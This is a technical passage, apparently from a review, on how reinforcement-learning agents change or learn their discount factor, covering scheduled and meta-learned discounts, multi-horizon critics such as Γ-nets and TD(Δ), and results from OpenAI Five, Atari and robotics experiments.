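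When François-Lavet and colleagues held γ at 0.99 and kept lowering the learning rate, the average value estimates fell, which they took as a sign that overestimation was decreasing. This is the closest their experiments come to showing a critic unlearn values that are too high, but the excess came from noise and approximation, and the discount factor did not change.

Chau (2022), in *Optimizing the Long-Term Behaviour of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Pushing and Grasping*, ran into the same problem with a simulated robot that had to sort objects into bins. The task required very high discount factors, which made the Q-values diverge unless training used double Q-learning. This method reduces the upward bias by choosing the next action with one network and evaluating it with another. Discount scheduling made no visible difference to performance. A schedule can postpone overestimation, but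 the critic still needs another safeguard against it at the final discount factor.

### OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five, a team of five neural networks that learned the strategy game Dota 2 by playing against itself, used far longer horizons. OpenAI (2018) reported raising γ from 0.998 to 0.9997 during a training run with PPO. The system chose an action about 7.5 times per second, so the half-life of a reward rose from 46 seconds to five minutes. OpenAI put the longest half-life in the original PPO paper at half a second, and said many researchers, including its own, had expected horizons this long to need fundamentally new methods.

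Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) describe the completed project in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define the horizon as the duration of one step in game time divided by 1−γ. The horizon rose from 60 to 840 seconds over the ten months of training. The final horizon corresponds to γ = 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984, the value given in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019).

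Almost all of that 14-minute horizon had to come from bootstrapping. With λ = 0.95, the training targets extended about 20 steps ahead on average, less than three seconds of play.

The run is poor evidence about the discount schedule because the learning rate and the weight each player gave to its teammates' rewards changed during the same months. Berner and colleagues changed settings whenever progress levelled off, and computing costs kept them from testing each change separately. They do not claim that their settings were the best.

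A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of the discount. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 3-minute horizon and resumed its training at longer horizons, with a baseline that continued at 3 minutes. They started with a skilled agent because they didn't expect an untrained one to plan over many minutes. Longer horizons led to higher win rates against the starting agent, with diminishing gains, up to the longest they tried, between 6 and 12 minutes. Extra practice alone doesn't explain the improvement, since the baseline also received more training; the critic and policy adapted to the longer horizon well enough for the agent to play better.

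A second full run gives less support for the longest horizons. Berner and colleagues trained an agent called Rerun from scratch with the final version of the game and network. On about day 20 they began raising its horizon from 180 to 360 seconds, spreading the change over a day or two. They had planned to go on to 840, but Rerun was already winning over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five, so they stopped. They list the increase from 360 to 840 seconds among the changes that turned out not to be important. Rerun reached that level without the longer horizon, but it also differed from the original in other ways, so the result doesn't show that the longer horizon was useless.

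### Raising the discount as the agent improves

A fixed schedule raises the discount factor whether or not the agent is ready. Prokhorov and Wunsch advised waiting for success before raising it, and Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Imitation Learning from Observation with Automatic Discount Scheduling*, built a rule that does this for robots learning from videos. The robot sees the demonstration but isn't given the demonstrator's actions, and it is rewarded at each step for how closely its own camera images match the demonstration.

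These rewards can mislead a robot with a long horizon. In one task, a robot arm had to pick up a basketball and drop it into a basket. When trained on the whole demonstration, the arm learned to sweep the ball out of view and move its empty gripper to the basket, because most of the later images still roughly matched the demonstration. Exploratory attempts that lifted the ball earned more at first but less later, since the arm usually dropped it. The arm quickly learned to grasp the ball when the same method used only the first part of the demonstration.

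Liu and colleagues therefore tie the discount to *k*, the number of steps over which the robot can already follow the demonstration:

$$\gamma = 0.2^{1/k}$$

The discount is set so that every reward after step *k* has a weight of at most 0.2 from the start of the episode. It is 0.85 at *k* = 10, 0.968 at *k* = 50 and 0.99 at *k* = 160. To measure progress, the method matches each image from the robot's attempt to the most similar image in a demonstration, then finds the longest sequence of matches that advance in the right order. *k* goes up by one if the robot's first *k* + 1 steps match a demonstration at least 90% as well as the two least similar demonstrations match each other. Because *k* never goes down, the discount never goes down either.

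In tests on nine simulated manipulation tasks, with eight runs per task, this adaptive method had the highest final success rate on seven. It consistently did better than the same learner with fixed discounts of 0.9, 0.93, 0.96 and 0.99. Liu and colleagues also tried two preset schedules that raised γ from 0.9 to 0.99, one over 500,000 frames and the other over one million. These generally did worse than the adaptive method. On the basketball task, the adaptive discount stopped rising for a while as the robot learned to grasp and lift the ball, then started rising again.

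The low discount here protects the agent from misleading rewards late in the episode. Liu and colleagues do not expect this problem in ordinary tasks with carefully designed rewards, but the example shows why the order of training can matter. A robot that starts with a discount of 0.99 learns to sweep the ball away. If a developer then lowered the discount, the critic could correct its estimate for grasping only if the robot had some experience of grasping.

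### A discount that drops at every reset

Schwarzer and colleagues combine a rising discount factor with periodic resets of the network. Their agent, BBF, has only 100,000 steps, about two hours of play, to learn each Atari game, so it trains heavily on what it has seen, with eight updates per step in the main version. After every 40,000 updates, a reset gives the final layers new random weights and moves the convolutional layers, which process the image, halfway towards random weights. Over the 10,000 updates after each reset, γ rises from 0.97 to 0.997, while the length of the *n*-step return falls from 10 steps to 3.

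Schwarzer and colleagues restart the schedule for *n* after each reset and describe γ as following the same schedule. This implies, though they don't state it, that γ returns to 0.97 every time. At eight updates per step, a full run has room for about 20 of these cycles, so BBF would repeatedly cut its effective horizon from 333 steps to 33.

The reset, however, destroys most of what the critic would need to reproduce the old values, so they don't have to decay. The final layers get new random weights, and the critic's outputs no longer reflect what it learned at 0.997. Some influence could survive in the convolutional layers, which keep part of their old weights, and in the replay buffer, which holds experience partly from policies trained at the higher discount. A target network that was not reset would be a more serious problem, since its old values would be used directly to compute the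 new targets.

The two schedules also help the critic relearn quickly. An exact backup multiplies a uniform error by 0.74 with 10-step returns and a discount factor of 0.97, but by 0.99 with 3-step returns and a discount factor of 0.997. Each cycle therefore begins with fast, rough learning and ends with slow learning at the long horizon. Schwarzer and colleagues base the falling *n* on a theoretical result that long returns converge faster but to less accurate values.

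In the paper's ablation on 26 games, with 15 runs per version, the rising discount did better than a fixed one. On another 29 games, which are not part of the standard two-hour benchmark, every component tested helped. The comparison with a fixed discount doesn't show whether dropping back to 0.97 is useful in itself. Testing that would require a version in which γ rises once and then stays at 0.997 through the later resets. Measuring how an ordinary critic unlearns its old values would require returning γ to 0.97 without a reset.

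### Why a falling schedule is a different problem

When rewards are non-negative, a schedule that raises the discount factor leaves the learned values too small for the new discount, and training has to increase them to include more distant reward. A schedule that lowers the discount factor leaves them too large, so training has to reduce them.

Lowering the discount gradually, the reverse of these schedules, also takes more backups than cutting it at once. The argument about the two critics works in reverse. If both start from the old values, the estimates of the critic on the gradual schedule never fall below those of the critic whose discount dropped at once, and neither critic's estimates fall below the correct new values. In the constant-reward example, an immediate cut from 0.99 to 0.9 brings the estimate from 100 to 10.5 after 50 backups, while 25 backups at 0.95 followed by 25 at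 0.9 bring it to 12.3. The gradual schedule does make smaller corrections, with a largest temporal-difference error of magnitude 4 compared with 9 for the immediate cut. This might matter for a neural network or for an actor that needs time to adjust.

Q-learning also responds differently to increases and cuts in the discount factor because its targets use the highest next Q-value. Suppose three actions in a state all lead to the same distant reward, worth 8.18 at the high discount factor and 0.115 at the low one. After an increase, the state has the right value once training raises any one of the three estimates to 8.18. After a cut, training has to lower all three, because a single estimate left at 8.18 keeps the state's value there. An agent that is still exploring will probably try that action and correct the estimate, but a critic that trains only on stored data may never correct it.

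A falling schedule has some advantages too. Exact backups converge faster at the lower discount factor, and an agent trained at a long horizon has probably already collected the distant rewards it needs to learn from. The three poor Seaquest runs had not collected them. Success with a rising schedule is therefore only weak evidence about falling schedules, and it doesn't show that they would do worse.

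Game scores are also an unreliable test of whether an agent has adapted to a lower discount factor. Most of these experiments judge an agent by its total score or win rate, which depends on distant rewards as well as near ones. An agent that stays too short-sighted on a rising schedule will tend to score badly, but one that keeps pursuing distant rewards after a cut may well score higher than one that has adapted correctly.

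## Discounts learned during training

Unlike preset schedules, meta-gradient methods adjust γ after each update in whichever direction appears to improve learning, so they can lower it as well as raise it. In *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, van Hasselt and Silver do this by tuning γ with gradient descent, alongside the network's weights.

### One step of the meta-gradient

The method uses two discount factors. The agent learns with an inner discount γ, which changes during training, while a reference discount γ_ref stays fixed and serves to judge the results. Each step has four parts:

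1. Update the agent's weights θ on a first sample of experience τ, using the current γ. If *f* stands for the ordinary learning update, the new weights are θ' = θ + f(τ, θ, γ).
2. Compute a loss *J* for the updated agent on a second sample τ', with rewards discounted at γ_ref.
3. Work out how a small change in γ would have changed that loss, using the chain rule.
4. Move γ a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

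In symbols, with β as the learning rate for γ, the last two parts are

$$\frac{dJ}{d\gamma} = \frac{\partial J(\tau', \theta', \gamma_{\text{ref}})}{\partial \theta'}\,\frac{d\theta'}{d\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \leftarrow \gamma - \beta\,\frac{dJ}{d\gamma}$$

As a small example, take the critic that receives a reward of 1 at every step, and let the loss be the squared difference between its estimate and the full return. The inner discount is 0.9, the reference discount is 0.99, and the critic's value is 10, which is exactly right at 0.9. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update gives

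$$V' = 10 + 0.1\,(1 + 10\gamma - 10)$$

At γ = 0.9, this leaves the value at 10, and V' changes by 1 per unit of γ. The full return at 0.99 is 100, so the loss is (100 − 10)² and its slope with respect to γ is −2 × 90 × 1 = −180. With β = 0.0001, γ rises from 0.9 to 0.918.

When the agent also chooses actions, Xu and colleagues judge the updated policy instead of the critic. On the second sample, they compute the policy-gradient direction

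$$\left(G_{\text{ref}} - V(s)\right) \nabla_{\theta'} \log \pi_{\theta'}(a \mid s)$$

where G_ref is the return at the reference discount. This is the usual actor-critic update, and a change in γ counts as an improvement if it moves the policy in the same direction.

Their Atari agent simplifies the calculation by including only the effect of γ on the latest update and ignoring how earlier values of γ influenced the current weights. It adjusts a number *x* and sets γ = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which keeps γ between 0 and 1. It uses each batch of experience both to train and to evaluate another batch's update, so the method needs no extra gameplay.

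### Values that lag behind the discount

After the step above, the correct value at the new discount of 0.918 is 12.2, but the critic's estimate is still 10. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* warns that when γ changes, the critic may still be approximating the old returns, and the policy may have specialised to them. The paper's example is a discount that moves from 0 to 1, which leaves the old values too low. A falling discount would leave them too high.

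How far the critic lags depends on how fast γ moves. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, prove a bound for exact backups under a fixed policy. Suppose rewards are at most *R* in size, the discount never exceeds γ_max, and it changes by at most δ per backup. Without the entropy bonus that their analysis includes, the error eventually falls to at most

$$\frac{R\,\delta}{(1-\gamma_{\max})^3}$$

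With rewards of up to 1 and a discount that stays at or below 0.9, the discount can change by almost 0.001 per backup while the critic's error stays below 1. If the discount can reach 0.99, the limit is one millionth per backup. The bound assumes that the changes don't depend on the critic, which is not true of a meta-learned discount, but it shows how much harder it is for the critic to keep up at long horizons.

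With the Atari agent's settings, γ could rise from 0.9 to 0.99 in roughly 2,400 updates if updates consistently pushed it upward. A neural network takes only a small step towards its targets in each update, so its value estimates could easily lag behind the change in γ.

Xu and colleagues give both the critic and the policy γ as an extra input, encoded as 16 numbers. The critic can then learn that a state is worth 10 at a discount of 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, and switch between the two as soon as γ changes. The extra input makes the function harder to learn, and the method relies on the network generalizing well to discounts it has rarely been trained on.

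The experiments covered 57 Atari games, with 200 million frames of training per game and IMPALA as the underlying agent. The table gives median scores at a reference discount of 0.995, with human performance as 100%. Tests began either from positions taken from human play or after a random number of idle actions.

| Version | Human starts | Idle starts |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed γ = 0.995 | 211.9% | 257.1% |
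| Learned γ, with γ as an input | 267.9% | 275.5% |
| Learned γ and λ, with both as inputs | 292.9% | 287.6% |
| Learned γ, without the input | 183% | not reported |

Learning γ helped more at a reference discount of 0.99 than at 0.995. At 0.99, the human-start score rose from 144.4% to 233.2%. At 0.995, the human-start score rose by 56 percentage points, but the idle-start score rose by only 18.

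The last row is the best evidence that old values matter here. Without γ as an input, the agent did worse with a learned discount than with a fixed one. One would expect this if the critic kept lagging behind γ, and would also expect adding the input to fix it.

But the experiment doesn't measure leftover values. It removes the input from the critic and the policy together, so the harm could have come from a policy that adapted too slowly. The input may also have helped in another way, such as by giving the networks a rough measure of training progress. A median over 57 games also doesn't show whether the harm occurred where γ rose or where it fell.

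To test directly whether the critic lags behind changes in γ, one could freeze γ and the policy partway through training, then compare the critic's values with fresh returns at that γ and with the values of a critic trained from scratch. If γ stayed frozen while training continued, any error caused by lag should shrink.

### Learned discounts that fall

Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues (2019), in *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report some of the few cases in which a discount fell during training. They learned the discount with meta-gradients, using a reference discount of 1 so that the score did not favour early rewards. They trained an actor-critic agent with several other adaptive parts eight times on each of 57 Atari games.

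The learned horizons varied widely between games. In *Robotank*, *Bank Heist* and *Tutankham*, they grew to almost 1,000 steps or more. The agent could choose to repeat an action up to six times, so 1,000 decisions could cover several thousand steps of the game. In *Surround* and *Double Dunk*, the discount fell during training.

Across all the games, the learned discount did slightly better than a hand-tuned one. An agent that trained directly on undiscounted returns did very poorly overall but well on a few games, such as *Bowling*. The same undiscounted objective was therefore much more useful for choosing γ than for training the critic and policy.

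Hessel and colleagues also had an agent learn to lower its discount in a simpler setting, where values are stored in a table. The agent starts in the middle of a chain of nine states. Moving left gives a penalty of 1, moving right gives a reward that grows towards the right-hand end, and reaching that end gives a further 9. Fixed discounts between 0.5 and 0.9 worked best. An agent that started at 0.95, which was too high, learned to reduce its discount and matched the best fixed settings within 5,000 steps.

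This shows that a discount can fall during training without harming performance, but old values were unlikely to do harm in this chain. Moving right is the best action in every state at 0.95 and at every lower discount, so even a critic that kept all its old values would have ranked the actions correctly. *Surround* and *Double Dunk* might be better tests, but their learning curves can't show whether the critic's values adjusted as the discount changed.

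### Why a low learned discount need not mean a short-sighted aim

The reference discount defines the objective, and the algorithm lowers the inner discount γ only when doing so appears to improve the score at the reference discount's longer horizon. A fall in γ therefore doesn't mean that the objective now gives more weight to early rewards.

The constant-reward example shows how this can happen. Suppose γ and γ_ref are both 0.99, but the critic estimates the value as 120 instead of 100. An update at a lower γ would bring the estimate down faster, so the meta-gradient reduces γ from 0.99 to 0.942 in one step, with the same learning rates as before. This lowers the next target from 119.8 to 114, closer to the correct long-horizon value.

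Noise can also make a low discount useful. In one test problem in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, the agent passes through ten states in order. Every second step gives a reward of 0.1, and the steps between give random rewards that average zero. Over the whole sequence, the regular rewards add up to 0.5, while the total of the random ones has a standard deviation of about 2.2. The algorithm adjusted a separate discount for each state to predict the undiscounted return more accurately, and it learned low discounts at the noisy states and high ones at the others.

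Once a critic without γ as an input has caught up with a low discount factor, it holds only short-horizon values, however the algorithm chose that discount factor. The reference score affects the weights only by changing γ, and a single number can't specify what each state is worth at a longer horizon.

In the corridor example, action A pays 1 now and action B pays 10 after 20 steps. An agent with an inner discount of 0.8 learns to take A, but B is worth 8.18 at a reference discount of 0.99, so taking A scores poorly. If the agent still sometimes tries B and the score is accurate, the meta-gradient should raise γ. B becomes the better action once γ exceeds about 0.89.

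The critic and actor can therefore have a short horizon while the process that sets their discount has a long one. If a developer lowers γ by hand to shorten the agent's horizon but leaves the reference discount at 0.995, the algorithm may raise γ again. To prevent this, they would need to lower the reference discount too, or switch off the meta-learning.

### When the score uses the wrong critic

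The argument above depends on the score reflecting the reference discount. In many agents the score reflects it only partly, because the second sample usually stops before the episode ends and bootstraps from the critic, which learned its values at the inner discount.

*Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* (Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre, 2022) shows that this can cause a lasting preference for short horizons. In the corridor, a critic trained at 0.8 values the first state after B at 0.144. A one-step score at a reference discount of 0.99 then values B at 0.99 × 0.144 = 0.143 instead of 8.18. Like the critic, this score ranks A above B, so nothing raises γ.

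Longer samples reduce this problem only if they cover enough of the return. The Atari agent in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* used 20-step samples. With a constant reward and a reference discount of 0.995, 90% of the correct return comes from later steps, and the critic would have to estimate that part.

Bonnet and colleagues tested the effect in Discounting Chain, a small environment where the best choice depends strongly on the horizon. They started γ at 0.95, too low for the best policy. Two standard meta-gradient methods failed to raise it and settled on a short-sighted policy. The agents used exact values for the inner discount, but these were the wrong values for the score. A lagging critic therefore could not have caused the failure.

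To fix this, they add a second output, or head, to the critic and train it at the reference discount. The score uses this head, while ordinary training still uses the first. With this change, both methods raised γ and found the best policy in Discounting Chain. In the video game *Snake*, with γ starting at 0.8, agents eventually reached the maximum return with or without the second head, but γ rose faster with it. They chose low starting values of γ to make the bias easier to see.

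The second head also weakens the objection about short-horizon values. It keeps learning long-horizon values while the inner discount γ is low, so the critic doesn't lose them. The two heads share most of the network's weights.

This bias makes the falling discounts in *Surround* and *Double Dunk* harder to interpret. Hessel and colleagues computed their meta-gradients on samples of only 15 decisions. If the ordinary critic estimated the rest of the undiscounted return, its short-horizon estimate counted at full weight in the score. The discount may have fallen because a shorter horizon helped the agent learn, or because the score undervalued distant rewards. Other games had horizons of 1,000 steps, so any such bias did not always prevent long horizons.

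### Other errors in the meta-gradient

Even with the right critic, a meta-gradient that looks only one update ahead can miss the longer-term effects of changing γ. A higher discount might make the next update noisier but lead to a better policy a thousand updates later. In *One Step at a Time*, Bonnet, Caron and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of looking more updates ahead in experiments on *Snake*, where the highest possible return is 143. They tuned γ, λ and two other loss settings, with three runs per version.

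| Updates ahead | Final return | Noise in the meta-gradient (one update = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| Weighted mix of 1 to 3 | 115 | 1.7 |
| Weighted mix of 1 to 5 | 113 | 2.6 |

Looking three updates ahead worked better than looking one ahead, but beyond three the noise outweighed the benefit. Mixing lookaheads of different lengths, with more weight on the shorter ones, kept most of the benefit with far less noise, much as the λ-return mixes *n*-step returns. When Bonnet and colleagues averaged 256 meta-gradients at every step in the ten-state prediction problem, longer lookaheads led to faster learning. This supports their view that noise is what limits long lookaheads in practice.

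Random sampling also causes a systematic error. An agent learns from a limited sample, so its updated weights differ from those the exact average update would give. Even if these differences average out in the weights, they don't in the score, because the score isn't a linear function of the weights. In *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2021) derive a bound on this error that shrinks with the square root of the sample size and grows with the number of updates in the lookahead.

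They identify a further error in how common software computes second derivatives of the policy objective. The error affects methods that tune γ by looking several updates ahead, but not those that look only one ahead. In tests on eight Atari games, a correction substantially improved a method that looked three updates ahead. Without the correction, that method could do worse than an ordinary actor-critic agent with no meta-learning. Some failures of learned discounts may therefore have little to do with old values in the critic.

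### Agents that tune more than the discount

In *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2020), Zahavy, Xu and colleagues extended the method to almost every adjustable number in IMPALA's loss, including γ, λ and the weights on the critic, policy and exploration terms. On Atari, they kept the reference discount at 0.995 and started the inner discount at about 0.99, so the inner horizon began at about half the reference horizon.

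Unlike the earlier outer loss, theirs includes the critic's error at the reference discount and penalizes changes to the policy. The error term can penalize settings that make the critic too short-sighted, and the policy penalty should discourage sudden shifts in the settings.

Their largest agent, STACX, also has extra policies and critics with their own learned discounts. These train the shared part of the network but don't choose actions. STACX reached a median score of 364% across 57 Atari games, compared with 243% for IMPALA. Performance improved as more settings became adjustable, so it's unclear from this result how much the learned discount contributed.

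### A different discount in each state

AdaGamma learns a separate discount for each state. A small network takes the state as input and outputs a discount γ(s) between 0.9 and 0.999, which the critic uses in its target. An obvious way to train this network is to minimize the squared temporal-difference error,

$$\left(r + \gamma(s) V(s') - V(s)\right)^2$$

but the discount then helps to set the target by which it is judged. Wang and colleagues warn that the network can reduce the error by relying less on later values, without learning anything about which states need a longer horizon.

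This objective would also be a poor way to correct old values. Suppose the constant-reward critic still outputs 100 after a developer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0.9. The temporal-difference error is zero at γ = 0.99, so training on this objective would return γ to 0.99 and leave the critic unchanged.

Noise in the next state's estimate lowers the best-fitting discount. If that estimate varies around 100 with a standard deviation of 10, independently of the current estimate, the best-fitting discount is 0.980. The critic then learns lower values at that discount, and further noise can push the discount down again. This is one way the discount could drift towards the lowest value allowed.

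AdaGamma instead trains the discount network to match a five-step return,

$$\left(r + \gamma(s) V(s') - G^{(5)}\right)^2$$

where G^(5) uses a separate reference discount. Changing γ(s) doesn't directly change this target, so lowering the discount no longer gives an easy way to reduce the loss.

Wang and colleagues compared the two objectives on a simulated robot navigation task, with five runs each. They checked the learned discounts in 2,048 states:

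| Objective | Mean discount | Standard deviation across states |
|---|---|---|
| Squared temporal-difference error | 0.911 | 0.0014 |
| Match to a five-step return | 0.971 | 0.022 |

With the first objective, nearly every state ended up with the same low discount. The full loss also includes three penalties that keep γ(s) near a chosen value, limit its variation and discourage values at the edges of the range. Removing any or all of them left the variation in γ(s) under the second objective almost unchanged, so the five-step return, rather than the penalties, keeps the discounts from collapsing to nearly a single value. The collapsed version scored only slightly worse on this task, 26.4 compared with 27.2.

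AdaGamma produced larger gains when added to soft actor-critic (SAC), a common method for continuous control, raising the average score on a simulated humanoid from 5,371 to 6,908. A fixed discount equal to AdaGamma's learned average did worse, which suggests that varying the discount between states helped. The earlier Atari experiments found no significant benefit from state-dependent discounts, so the advantage may depend on the task or the training method. In a four-week trial with about a million users of JD Logistics, a delivery service, AdaGamma's coupon recommendations also led to more orders per user than those of standard SAC.

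The five-step target still contains the critic's own estimate, so old values can affect the learned discount. If the critic's estimate is 100 and the reference discount has dropped to 0.9, the target is 63.1. The best-matching discount, 0.62, is below the permitted range, so the network would move to its minimum of 0.9. This helps here because a low discount removes the excess faster.

AdaGamma also uses its reference discount differently from meta-gradient learning. On the navigation task, its main version slowly moves the reference towards the average of the learned discounts, so both can fall together. A low learned discount in AdaGamma is therefore weaker evidence of a long-horizon aim than one chosen against a fixed reference of 0.995.

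## Critics that hold values for several discounts

A developer who lowers γ may want to erase the long-horizon values, or may only want the agent to stop using them. An ordinary critic holds one set of values, so training at the new discount factor does both by overwriting them. Some critics hold values for several discount factors at once. With these, the developer lowers γ by switching the agent to a different output, and the long-horizon values stay in the network.

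Holding values for several discounts can save a lot of time when the discount changes. In the corridor example, the agent kept choosing B through nine backups after the discount dropped from 0.99 to 0.8. A critic that already has accurate values at 0.8 gives 1 for A and 0.115 for B, so an agent that acts on those values switches to A at once.

### The discount as an input

A single transition can train values at any number of discounts, because it records a reward and no discount. For each discount γ_k, the temporal-difference error is

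$$\delta_k = r + \gamma_k V(s', \gamma_k) - V(s, \gamma_k)$$

Each value estimate bootstraps only from estimates at the same discount. If the values were stored in a table, errors in the estimates at 0.99 therefore could not affect those at 0.9.

In *Gamma-Nets*, Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues (2020) train a network that takes the discount as an input alongside the state. A Γ-net trains at several discounts on every transition, whereas some meta-gradient agents have the same input but train only at the current discount. The Atari experiments used eight discounts per transition, always including those with horizons of 1 and 100 steps. Sherstan and colleagues drew three of the other six evenly over γ and three evenly over the horizon. Drawing all six evenly over γ would have put about 91% of them below 0.9, where the horizon is less than ten steps.

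In one test, a person steered a robot arm around a wire maze while a linear version of the method predicted the speed of the arm's shoulder joint. The table compares this version's total error with that of predictors trained at a single discount.

| Discount | Γ-net | Single-discount predictor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,025 | 1,124 |
| 0.967 | 602 | 822 |
| 0.983 | 379 | 440 |
| 0.99 | 273 | 253 |

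On Atari, Γ-nets were slightly less accurate than a separate network for each discount. For horizons between those of the separate networks, interpolating between two of the networks was also more accurate than using the Γ-net. All these tests measured predictions for a fixed policy or a human operator, so they don't show how well an agent would act on a Γ-net's values.

Changing the critic's discount input from 0.99 to 0.9 immediately gives short-horizon values, as accurately as the network has learned them. Changing it back recovers the long-horizon values, unless later training has altered the weights that both sets of values share.

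### A separate output for each discount

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (Fedus, Gelada and colleagues, 2019) gives the critic one output layer per discount, and all the layers take the same features as input. The aim was an agent with hyperbolic discounting, which weights a reward after *t* steps by 1/(1+kt) and matches human and animal choices better than a fixed γ. No single γ produces these weights, but a mixture of discounts can. With k = 1, averaging γ^t evenly over all discounts from 0 to 1 gives exactly 1/(1+t). The agent can therefore learn ordinary Q-values at several discounts and combine them.

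"Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons" (Fedus et al., 2019) extended Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, to learn values for ten discounts, the largest 0.99. An agent that combined these values to approximate hyperbolic discounting beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 Atari games, with three runs per game. An agent that learned all ten sets of values but acted only on those for the largest discount did nearly as well, so the gain came mostly from learning the extra values rather than acting on them.

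In the full results, this second agent, called Multi-Rainbow, scored higher than Rainbow on 39 of 60 games, lower on 18 and the same on three. Some differences were very large, with the score rising from 11,792 to 64,985 on *Seaquest* and falling from 21,591 to 889 on *Private Eye*. With so few runs, the result on any single game is weak evidence. Adding the extra outputs to C51, a simpler agent that learns a distribution of returns, helped on nine of ten games.

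### A sum of differences

TD(Δ), the method that Romoff and colleagues developed, stores the differences between values at neighbouring discounts. For discounts γ_0 < γ_1 < … < γ_Z, the components are

$$W_0 = V_{\gamma_0}, \qquad W_z = V_{\gamma_z} - V_{\gamma_{z-1}}$$

Adding the components up to *z* gives the value at γ_z. Subtracting the Bellman equations at the two discounts cancels the rewards, as in the earlier calculation of the initial excess, and leaves

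$$W_z(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, (\gamma_z - \gamma_{z-1})\, V_{\gamma_{z-1}}(s') + \gamma_z W_z(s') \,\right]$$

This is a Bellman equation with discount γ_z, in which the value at the next lower discount supplies the reward. Each component's target depends only on that component and the lower ones.

With discounts of 0, 0.9 and 0.99 and a reward of 1 per step, the values are 1, 10 and 100. The components are the first value and the differences between successive values, so they are 1, 9 and 90. They satisfy the equation, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.9 × 9 = 9 and 0.09 × 10 + 0.99 × 90 = 90. When the discount is lowered from 0.99 to 0.9, dropping the last component leaves 1 + 9 = 10, the correct value at 0.9. This takes no backups, whereas an ordinary critic starting from 100 needs 43 to get within 1 of 10.

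Raising the discount differs from lowering it. Romoff and colleagues point out that a longer horizon can be added at any time by starting a new component at zero, which leaves the current estimate unchanged. The new component then needs the same 448 backups as an ordinary critic to come within 1 of its correct value. If the developer saved the old component, adding it back immediately restores the value of 100.

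### When errors in the components cancel

Dropping a component gives the right answer only if the remaining components are accurate. An accurate total does not guarantee this. Suppose the components are 1, 40 and 59. They add up to 100, but the first two give 41 at a discount of 0.9, where 10 is correct. The second component has a temporal-difference error of −3.1 and the third has one of +3.1, so the total doesn't change while training corrects them:

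| Backups | Second component | Third component | Total | Value after dropping the third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 59 | 100 | 41 |
| 10 | 19.8 | 79.2 | 100 | 20.8 |
| 20 | 12.8 | 86.2 | 100 | 13.8 |
| 33 | 10.0 | 89.0 | 100 | 11.0 |

Romoff and colleagues prove that the sum of the components can follow exactly the same path as an ordinary critic. This holds with linear function approximation when every component uses the same learning rate, the multi-step settings match, and the components' starting weights add up to the ordinary critic's. A developer therefore can't tell from the sum's accuracy whether the individual components are right. Before dropping a component, a developer should compare the sum of the others with returns computed at the lower discount factor.

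The loss also has to tie each component to its own discount. One of Romoff and colleagues' baselines, PPO+, has the same number of outputs but adds them before computing a single loss. If three such outputs start equal and receive equal updates, each ends at 33.3 in the constant-reward example. Dropping one leaves a sum of 66.7, which isn't the value at any of the three discounts.

### How TD(Δ) performed

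Romoff and colleagues compared PPO, PPO+ and two versions of TD(Δ) on nine Atari games with frequent rewards, using a longest discount of 0.99 and ten runs per game. The table gives mean final scores for five of the games and includes the TD(Δ) version that caps λ at 1.

| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | PPO | PPO+ | TD(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 21,038 | 23,511 | 29,014 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 1,876 | 2,241 |
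| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 10,594 | 13,092 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 7,006 | 3,291 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,870 | 2,440 |

TD(Δ) did better where rewards were frequent and worse where they were rarer. Romoff and colleagues attribute the worse results to a bias from the shortest horizons, which spreads to the longer components because they learn from the shorter ones. Using only two components and starting from a longer horizon raised the final scores on *Zaxxon* and *Wizard of Wor* to about the baselines' level.

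Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker (2019), in *Composite Q-learning*, adapted TD(Δ) to learn from a replay buffer. On Walker2d, a simulated walking robot, this version performed better and more consistently than TD3, the actor-critic method they built it on. Their own method did better still. It splits the value into one part that predicts the next *n* rewards and another that predicts everything after them, both at the same discount. In the constant-reward example with γ = 0.99 and *n* = 10, the first part is worth 9.6. Acting on that part alone would ignore every reward after the next ten, whereas a discount of 0.9 still gives later rewards some weight.

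None of these experiments removed the long-horizon part of a trained critic. They show that critics can learn the separate parts well enough for their sum to improve an agent, but testing the accuracy of each part would give stronger evidence.

### Short-horizon values of a long-horizon policy

A value at a discount of 0.9 may be exact and still describe a policy that the agent learned at 0.99. In Kalweit and colleagues' version of TD(Δ), a single actor is trained on the sum of all the components and chooses the next action in every component's target. The lower components therefore estimate how much short-term reward the long-horizon policy collects. The same is true of the short-term part of their own method.

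In the earlier example with a one-off payment of 15 for leaving, the agent always stays when the discount factor is 0.99. At 0.9, always staying is worth only 10, so an agent that compares this value with the payment leaves immediately instead of at the 28th backup. The value of 10 is then out of date, because it assumes the agent never leaves. If the agent will leave on the next step, staying once more is worth 14.5, and the critic needs another backup to learn this.

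Switching outputs thus starts a round of policy iteration with the evaluation already done. If the values are exact, choosing the best actions under them can't make the policy worse at the new discount, but reaching the best policy may take several rounds. A separate actor adds a further delay.

In Q-learning, each output can use its own best next action in its target. The output for 0.9 then learns the optimal values at 0.9 rather than the values of the long-horizon policy, even while the agent acts on the output for 0.99. The 0.9 output still learns from the agent's experience, which may include few of the actions that a short-horizon agent would prefer.

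### Agents that choose among discounts

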